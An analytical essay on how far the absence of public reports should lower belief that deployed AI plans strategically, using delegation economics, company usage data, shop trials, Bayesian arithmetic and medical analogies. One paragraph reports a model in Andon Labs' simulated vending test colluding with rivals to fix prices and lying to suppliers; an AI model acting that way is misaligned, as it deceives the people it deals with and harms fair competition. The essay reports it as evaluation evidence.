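Because checking takes so much time, people will delegate the tasks that are quickest to check. To extend the example above, suppose a company has 100 eight-hour jobs. Ninety take an hour to check, while the other ten are strategic and take seven. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time at everything, the company should delegate all of the ninety and none of the ten. After a year, it would have ninety records of the AI's routine work and none of its strategic work, even though the AI is equally good at both.

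If the AI's success rate rose above 87.5%, the ten strategic jobs would become worth delegating as well. Real companies differ in their costs and their willingness to take risks, so they would not all start delegating these jobs at the same time. Still, the amount of strategic work they delegate could rise fairly quickly even if reliability improved slowly. The people delegating it would also have little experience of how AI behaves in such work.

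Actual use looks much like this. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Among the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed, 80% wanted higher productivity from their agents and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. The researchers note that a team can measure productivity by timing a task, but needs a long time to confirm that risk has fallen. *Agentic AI in Industry* found that most uses were close to code, where compilers, tests and logs do part of the checking, and notes that the checks on requirements and system architecture are much weaker.

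Programmers built these agents and tried them first on their own work, so software might have led even if it had been hard to check. Other industries are catching up. In Pan and colleagues' survey, where one system could belong to several fields, finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%) were nearly as common as technology (48%). But the uses described in the survey, such as preparing requests for insurance approval or sorting reports of technical faults, are routine, and someone can look over the results quickly.

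Training also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best when a computer can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests included tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The manager's reluctance may therefore be partly correct. AI probably is weaker at the work she keeps for herself, though neither she nor the developer collects much evidence about how much weaker.

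### Agents inside AI companies

The usage figures from 2025 and early 2026 are already out of date, and AI use has since grown fastest at the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents in the company's research organisation worked less total time than its staff until June. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

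OpenAI's agents also finish more of their long tasks alone. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), a November follow-up, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing the code that runs them for users. Both kinds of work are technical, and programmers can test code, so ease of checking does not guarantee success.

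Delegating long tasks is therefore no longer rare, at least at OpenAI, but planning has shifted to AI much less. OpenAI classified what its agents wrote by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of their output. People set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

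OpenAI's measure probably understates how much its agents plan. It counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, and writing a plan takes far fewer tokens than carrying it out. If an agent chose the whole direction of an experiment in one paragraph and then wrote 5,000 lines of code to run it, nearly all of its output would count as coding.

High-level planning can also be a small share of agents' work and still add up to a large amount. OpenAI reports that its agents did more of every type of research activity in August than in January, so the amount of high-level planning grew even though its share stayed minimal. In a research organisation of 1,000 people with OpenAI's ratio of agent to human labour, agents would do 31 working days of high-level planning every day if they spent only 1% of their time on it.

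In the coding sessions, too, a small share can amount to many cases. Only one turn in a thousand passed 45 minutes, but Anthropic's 400,000 sessions had about four turns each. If the rate was the same, roughly 1,600 of those 1.6 million turns were that long. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which leaves about 270,000 that did not. Both samples cover only part of one developer's traffic. Actions on complex tasks were also less likely to involve a person than actions on the simplest ones (67% against 87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a long job.

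Many of those actions were trivial, and nobody knows how many belonged to a plan that an AI had made against an opponent. In existing records, strategy is a small share of what people delegate to AI, but they could still easily be delegating it thousands of times a day.

### Handing over a whole business

A few experimenters have deliberately let an AI do the planning. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

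The AI running the shop showed some initiative, such as finding suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted, but it planned badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would bear the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from a nearby fridge. Customers talked it into discounts, and within days of announcing that it would end them, it was offering them again. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800.

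Newer models did better in a second phase, and by the end of 2025 the business was mostly making money. Much of the improvement came from people giving the AI better records and making it look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second AI, made chief executive to impose discipline, approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop's better results were therefore only partly evidence that the AI planned better. The same would be true for a manager who tidied her supplier files in the same month that she changed models.

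Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, in which a model manages a vending business for a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of about $8,000, well above any earlier model's result. In a variant with several competing AI businesses, the model persuaded its rivals to fix prices. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, to get better terms. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and its suppliers were simulated, so the result does not show how it would treat real ones. But the model was choosing its actions over time as others responded to them, which the AI running the office shop had mostly failed to do less than a year earlier.

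Later in 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent chose the stock and hired the human staff. Trials like these are much easier to learn from than ordinary use, because the organisers hand over the strategy from the first day, keep every message and all the accounts, and want to publish the results whatever they are. Project Deal had similar advantages. A sauce company that put an AI in charge of its jar contract would risk its supply of jars to get the same information, and would then have reason to keep it private.

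## How much the absence of reports should count

Suppose a year passes without a credible report from an ordinary user that an AI planned better than they could have. The more such reports we would expect if the ability existed, the more their absence should lower our belief in it. In reality, Project Deal and Andon Labs' simulated shops both found some skill at bargaining, but their organisers had set out to look for it.

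### Ten reports from a million tasks

Nobody has measured the quantities this calculation needs, so every input is illustrative. Suppose people face a million strategic tasks a year that matter at least as much as the jar contract. They hand 1% of these to an AI together with the planning, and the AI plans well and succeeds each time. In 5% of those successes someone notices that the AI made the difference, and 2% of the people who notice make a report that outsiders find credible:

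1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10 reports.

The AI has displayed strategic ability 10,000 times, and the public has heard about ten of them. The detection rate, the chance that one display leads to a credible public report, is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand.

Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. A trading firm that scores all its decisions is more likely than the sauce company to notice a good plan, but less likely to tell anyone. The 2% therefore has to apply to the people who notice, and they may be unusually secretive.

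Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the answer, but some inputs could be further off than others. The table changes one input at a time, over ranges that are also illustrative.

| Input | Low value | Starting value | High value | Reports a year, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic tasks a year | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3 to 30 |
| Share delegated with the planning | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 2 to 50 |
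| Share of successes noticed | 1% | 5% | 20% | 2 to 40 |
| Share of those credibly reported | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 0.5 to 50 |

Given these ranges, reporting matters most, because the answer varies a hundredfold across its range. That range is wide because some firms have far more reason to publish than others. Delegation matters second most and could change fastest, since a small gain in reliability might make many strategic jobs worth handing over to AI at once.

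### Would something get out?

With so many people using AI, it seems that somebody would report a display of strategic ability. The arithmetic supports this if each display becomes public independently of the others. If each of N displays has a chance d of producing a report, the chance that none does is (1 − d)^N, which is close to e^(−Nd) when d is small. With ten expected reports (Nd = 10), the chance of no reports is then about e^(−10), or one in 22,000.

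Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a change of belief. Let π be the probability that someone gives the ability beforehand, and q the chance of silence if the ability exists. If silence is certain when the ability does not exist, the revised probability is

πq / (πq + 1 − π).

Someone who starts at 50% ends below 0.005%. On these assumptions, a silent year would all but prove that AI lacked the ability.

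Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, formalized the same intuition with a model in which each person who knows a secret has a small chance of leaking it each year, and one leak exposes everything. He estimated that chance from three exposed secrets: American surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but at the lowest rate his formula gives a conspiracy of 1,000 people only a 4% chance of exposure in ten years.

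In the illustrative calculation, 500 people a year notice what the AI did and 2% of them report it, which gives ten reports a year. At Grimes's leak rates, they would produce between 0.002 and 0.12, so the calculation already assumes that they are far more likely to talk than his conspirators. That could well be right, since a purchasing manager won't be prosecuted for praising software. But she also has less to gain by speaking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* sets out the philosopher Charles Pigden's view that people should expect a secret to come out when whoever reveals it stands to gain a lot and lose little. An employee who exposes mass surveillance can hope to stop it, whereas a manager who credits the AI exposes no wrongdoing and gives up some of the praise for her own work.

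People often reason that if something were true, they would have heard. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's five conditions for this inference to work. There must be a source, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for a report, the source must have stayed silent, and the listener must be able to receive any report it made. A sports fan can safely infer that her team has not traded its star player, because reporters compete to break such news. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply, on the grounds that he would have heard. It had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage. Jar contracts fall short on both coverage and time, since no reporter covers them and a supply guarantee may take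 years to prove its worth.

Calculating the figure of one in 22,000 also meant assuming that the expected number of reports is known to be ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found this mistake in estimates that multiply several very uncertain factors to predict how many alien civilisations people should be able to detect. In a toy version, they gave nine factors a best guess of 0.1 each. For a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies 100 expected civilisations and a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that there are none. When they let each factor fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes low at once.

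The same happens with the AI figures. Suppose each of the three percentages is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. That makes 27 equally likely combinations, and in ten of them the expected number of reports is one or fewer. The average expected number of reports rises to about 500, but the chance of no reports also rises, from 0.005% to 22%. Someone who started with 50% confidence would now drop only to 18%.

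### When one obstacle silences everyone

When the reporting rate is uncertain, missing reports are not independent pieces of evidence, because if people report less than expected, they do so everywhere. A shared obstacle can also block all the reports together. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of staying at a cabin in the snow. If he looks for bear tracks and finds none, that is evidence that no bear has visited. But if he is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, finding none is not evidence, however much snow he searches.

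Suppose there is an even chance that such a friend is at work on reports about AI. If common conditions suppress every report with probability s, and otherwise λ reports are expected, the chance of silence when the ability exists is

q = s + (1 − s)e^(−λ).

With s at 0.5 and λ at 10, q is almost exactly one half, and a belief of 50% falls only to one third. Adding users barely changes this, because q would still be one half even if a billion tasks made e^(−λ) practically zero.

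| Chance that common conditions suppress all reports | Belief after silence, starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 47% | 78% |

Complete suppression is a strong assumption, though. Suppose instead that the common conditions, when they hold, block 90% of reports. One report is then expected instead of ten, the chance of silence under those conditions is 37%, and the belief of 50% falls to about 16%. With ten million tasks instead of one million, ten reports would be expected even under those conditions, and silence would again be close to proof. A large number of users therefore makes silence informative if the obstacles let some reports through, but not if they block nearly all of them.

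Few of the obstacles seem likely to silence everyone at once. Memory lapses and luck affect people separately, so one manager may forget the AI's suggestion while another still has the conversation open. Firms that bargain are often secretive, but vendors, former employees and suppliers who keep losing negotiations all have reasons to talk.

Other obstacles affect many users at once. A handful of developers supply most of the leading models, so one product default that leaves planning to the user, or one standard contract term under which logs are deleted after 30 days, affects thousands of companies. Stigma can affect a whole profession. The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the EU don't require anyone to report good plans, though they don't prevent voluntary reports.

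The most plausible obstacle that could prevent nearly all reports is that hardly any ordinary user can see what would have happened without the AI. But this obstacle weakens as the AI's ability grows, because it takes far fewer negotiations to notice a large improvement than a modest one. The absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against brilliant strategic ability than against moderately good ability.

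Reports from some users don't show how many others have had the same experience. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* compares two imaginary landscapes. In the first, birds live at 50% of the sites, and a surveyor has an 80% chance of detecting them on each visit. In the second, they live at 80% of the sites, but most of those sites either almost always or almost never yield a detection. After two visits to each site, the records from the two landscapes are nearly identical. If some companies publish everything and others publish nothing, their reports could be ambiguous in the same way, and more press releases from the first group would not resolve the ambiguity.

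### True reports among false ones

The example so far assumes that every report is true. In practice, some managers will credit an AI with a saving that came from cheaper gas, and some companies will advertise successes they never had. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are 99 mistaken or promotional reports alongside the ten true ones, and that readers cannot tell them apart. Each report then has a 10 in 109 chance of being true, or about 9%. A sceptic who dismissed all 109 would be right about 91% of them but would not notice the ability.

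Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn girl who tested positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. The test's estimated false-positive rate was one in 14,000, but only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, so the chance that she had it was about 5%.

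Her doctors could follow up with other tests, but a reader of press releases usually can't. Counting reports doesn't help the reader much either. If false reports appear at a rate of 99 a year whether or not the ability exists, and the ability would add 10 true ones, the reader should expect 109 reports with the ability and 99 without it. Chance alone moves such totals by about ten either way. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the ability exists should rise only to 62% after seeing 109 reports, and fall only to 38% after seeing 99. Even this assumes that the reader knows the usual number of false reports, which nobody has measured.

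False reports weaken the evidence both for and against strategic ability in deployed AI. They lead people to disbelieve true reports, and they prevent a complete absence of reports, which might have counted against the ability.

### What zero reports can rule out

In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand considered what a doctor can conclude about the risk of a complication when none of n patients has had one. If the true risk is r and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which medical statisticians call the "rule of three". A doctor who has seen no complications in 300 operations can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is at most 1%.

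Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The results were still compatible with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 in one series and up to 12 in 100 in another, so a perfect record in a small series is weak evidence of safety.

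The rule supposes that every complication comes to the doctor's attention. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe how vets allow for tests that miss some infected animals, which they do by multiplying the share infected by the chance of detection. The same step corrects the rule for AI. If AI displays strategic ability in a share r of N delegated tasks, and each display has a detection rate d, the chance of no reports is (1 − rd)^N, and silence limits r to

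3 / (N × d).

In the illustrative case, N is 10,000 and d is one in a thousand, so the limit is 30%. A year without reports would be compatible with AI planning impressively in almost a third of its tasks. Ignoring the detection rate would put the limit at 0.03%. If the detection rate were one in ten thousand, the formula would give 300%, so the absence of reports would not rule out any frequency.

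Two clinics in Indonesia show how much the correction can matter. In *Freedom from infection*, Nelli, Surendra and colleagues (2024) modelled the steps an infected person must go through to appear in the records, which are falling ill, going to a clinic and getting tested. Both clinics reported no malaria for three years. One tested large numbers of patients throughout, and the modelled probability that its area was practically free of malaria was close to 1. The other saw an average of 337 people with fever each month and tested one or two. The model's estimates of infection in its area ranged from zero to 150 per 10,000 people.

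Nelli and colleagues also describe Magelang, one of the two districts they studied. After officials declared it free of malaria in 2014, the district spent less on prevention and tested fewer people, so an absence of reported cases became weaker evidence that malaria was absent. It had a significant outbreak within a year.

The corrected rule still requires the tasks to be independent. If there is more than a 5% chance that shared conditions suppress all reports, the probability of seeing no reports stays above 5% however many tasks there are, so the absence of reports cannot establish an upper limit at 95% confidence.

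The rule also leaves out prior knowledge. Winkler and colleagues return to one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, a new dye for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, but the older dye had harmed only 0.15% of patients. Assuming that the new dye was probably similar, they got a limit of 0.11%. Prior knowledge about AI could move the answer either way. Someone who has read about the price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulation has reason to start with a higher probability than someone who knows only how badly Claude first ran a shop.

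### Drug side effects as a measured case

Researchers have measured how often health workers voluntarily report suspected drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the reactions found by intensive data collection. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

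Even serious reactions often went unreported. The median under-reporting rate was 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, and 95% in hospital studies that looked at more serious reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems, and cite earlier work that tied it strongly to health workers' knowledge and attitudes. Colleagues who trained together may share both, so their failures to report are unlikely to be independent.

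A median unreported share of 94% implies a detection rate of about 6%, sixty times the illustrative rate for AI. At 6%, the 10,000 displays would produce 600 reports, and a year without reports would imply that at most 0.5% of tasks included a display.

But AI strategy is probably much less likely to be detected than a drug reaction. A doctor who suspects a reaction has an official place to report it and loses no credit for her work by doing so. The purchasing manager has no such place, could lose credit by reporting the AI's strategy, and may have an employer who prefers that she keep quiet. Patients also react in similar ways to the same drug, so a regulator can combine many doubtful reports of the same rash into a convincing pattern. Reports of AI strategy are harder to combine because a plan for handling one glassworks may resemble no other plan.

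The comparison also fails for a more basic reason. In the drug studies, researchers examined a group of patients intensively to find the reactions, then looked for matching reports, so they could calculate what share had been reported. Nobody has counted the good plans in a large sample of AI-planned negotiations, so nobody can calculate what share of them the public hears about.

### What would raise the detection rate

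Three measures would help, and each repairs a different step.

| Measure | What it repairs | Main costs | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of models to users | The missing comparison | Some users get worse help, and the trial needs hundreds of cases | Rare brilliant plans, which an average conceals |
| Scored decisions | Vague or forgotten results | Staff time, and pressure to chase the score | Whether the AI caused the result |
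| Outside access to records | Misplaced credit and false claims | Privacy, trade secrets and reviewers' time | Calls, meetings and anything nobody stored |

Random assignment, as in Project Deal, reveals a better model even if none of its users notices anything. To detect the 2% saving in the earlier pricing example, a large retailer would need about 250 negotiations with the AI and 250 without. If each contract is worth $100,000 and the saving is real, the retailer would miss out on $500,000 in the negotiations without the AI. Employees may resent getting the weaker tool. A developer that ran such a trial on paying customers would need their consent and would have to ask them how the negotiations ended.

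For that price, the retailer gets better evidence than a year without reports would provide. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it exists. If the trial found nothing, a 50% probability that the AI could save 2% would fall to about 17%. A year without reports would lower it only to one third, assuming an even chance that a real saving would be kept secret. The trial provides this evidence only if the retailer commits to publishing before it knows the result. Otherwise, the retailer might keep a valuable advantage secret, and readers would again have to interpret the absence of a report.

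Scoring decisions costs much less. The manager would set a target before each negotiation and record the result afterwards. At an hour per decision and $50 an hour, 500 decisions would cost $25,000. The larger problem is that people aim for a good score. A buyer judged on price may reject the AI's advice to pay more for guaranteed supply, and the AI's best strategic idea would then be scored as a failure.

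Outside access helps most with deciding which reports to believe. Suppose independent reviewers could read the conversations behind all 109 reports, and they rejected nine in ten of the false ones and kept nine in ten of the true ones. About nine true reports and ten false ones would remain, raising the share that are true from 9% to 48%. At two working days per report, checking them all would take one person most of a year. Companies would also have to keep records they would rather delete, and trust the reviewers with them.

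Giving researchers access to a random sample of records, including those of companies that had reported nothing, could do more. It would provide the count that drug safety has and AI lacks, and it wouldn't depend on anyone being willing to report. If it reduced the chance of complete suppression from 50% to 10%, a year without reports would lower a belief of 50% to 9%. Training users to notice ten times as many good plans would still leave that belief at one third after such a year, because the same conditions could suppress 100 reports as easily as ten.

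Meletis and colleagues propose choosing the surveillance programme with the lowest total cost, counting both the programme itself and the expected cost of what it would miss. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of having the ability, and nobody will discover it without the retailer's trial. If the trial would cut the chance of an undetected ability from 50% to 10%, spending $500,000 on it is worthwhile if missing the ability would cost more than $1.25 million. The sauce company could never recover the $500,000 from selling jars, but a large retailer might. A government that relied on early warning could justify spending far more, though it would have to estimate what being caught unprepared would cost.
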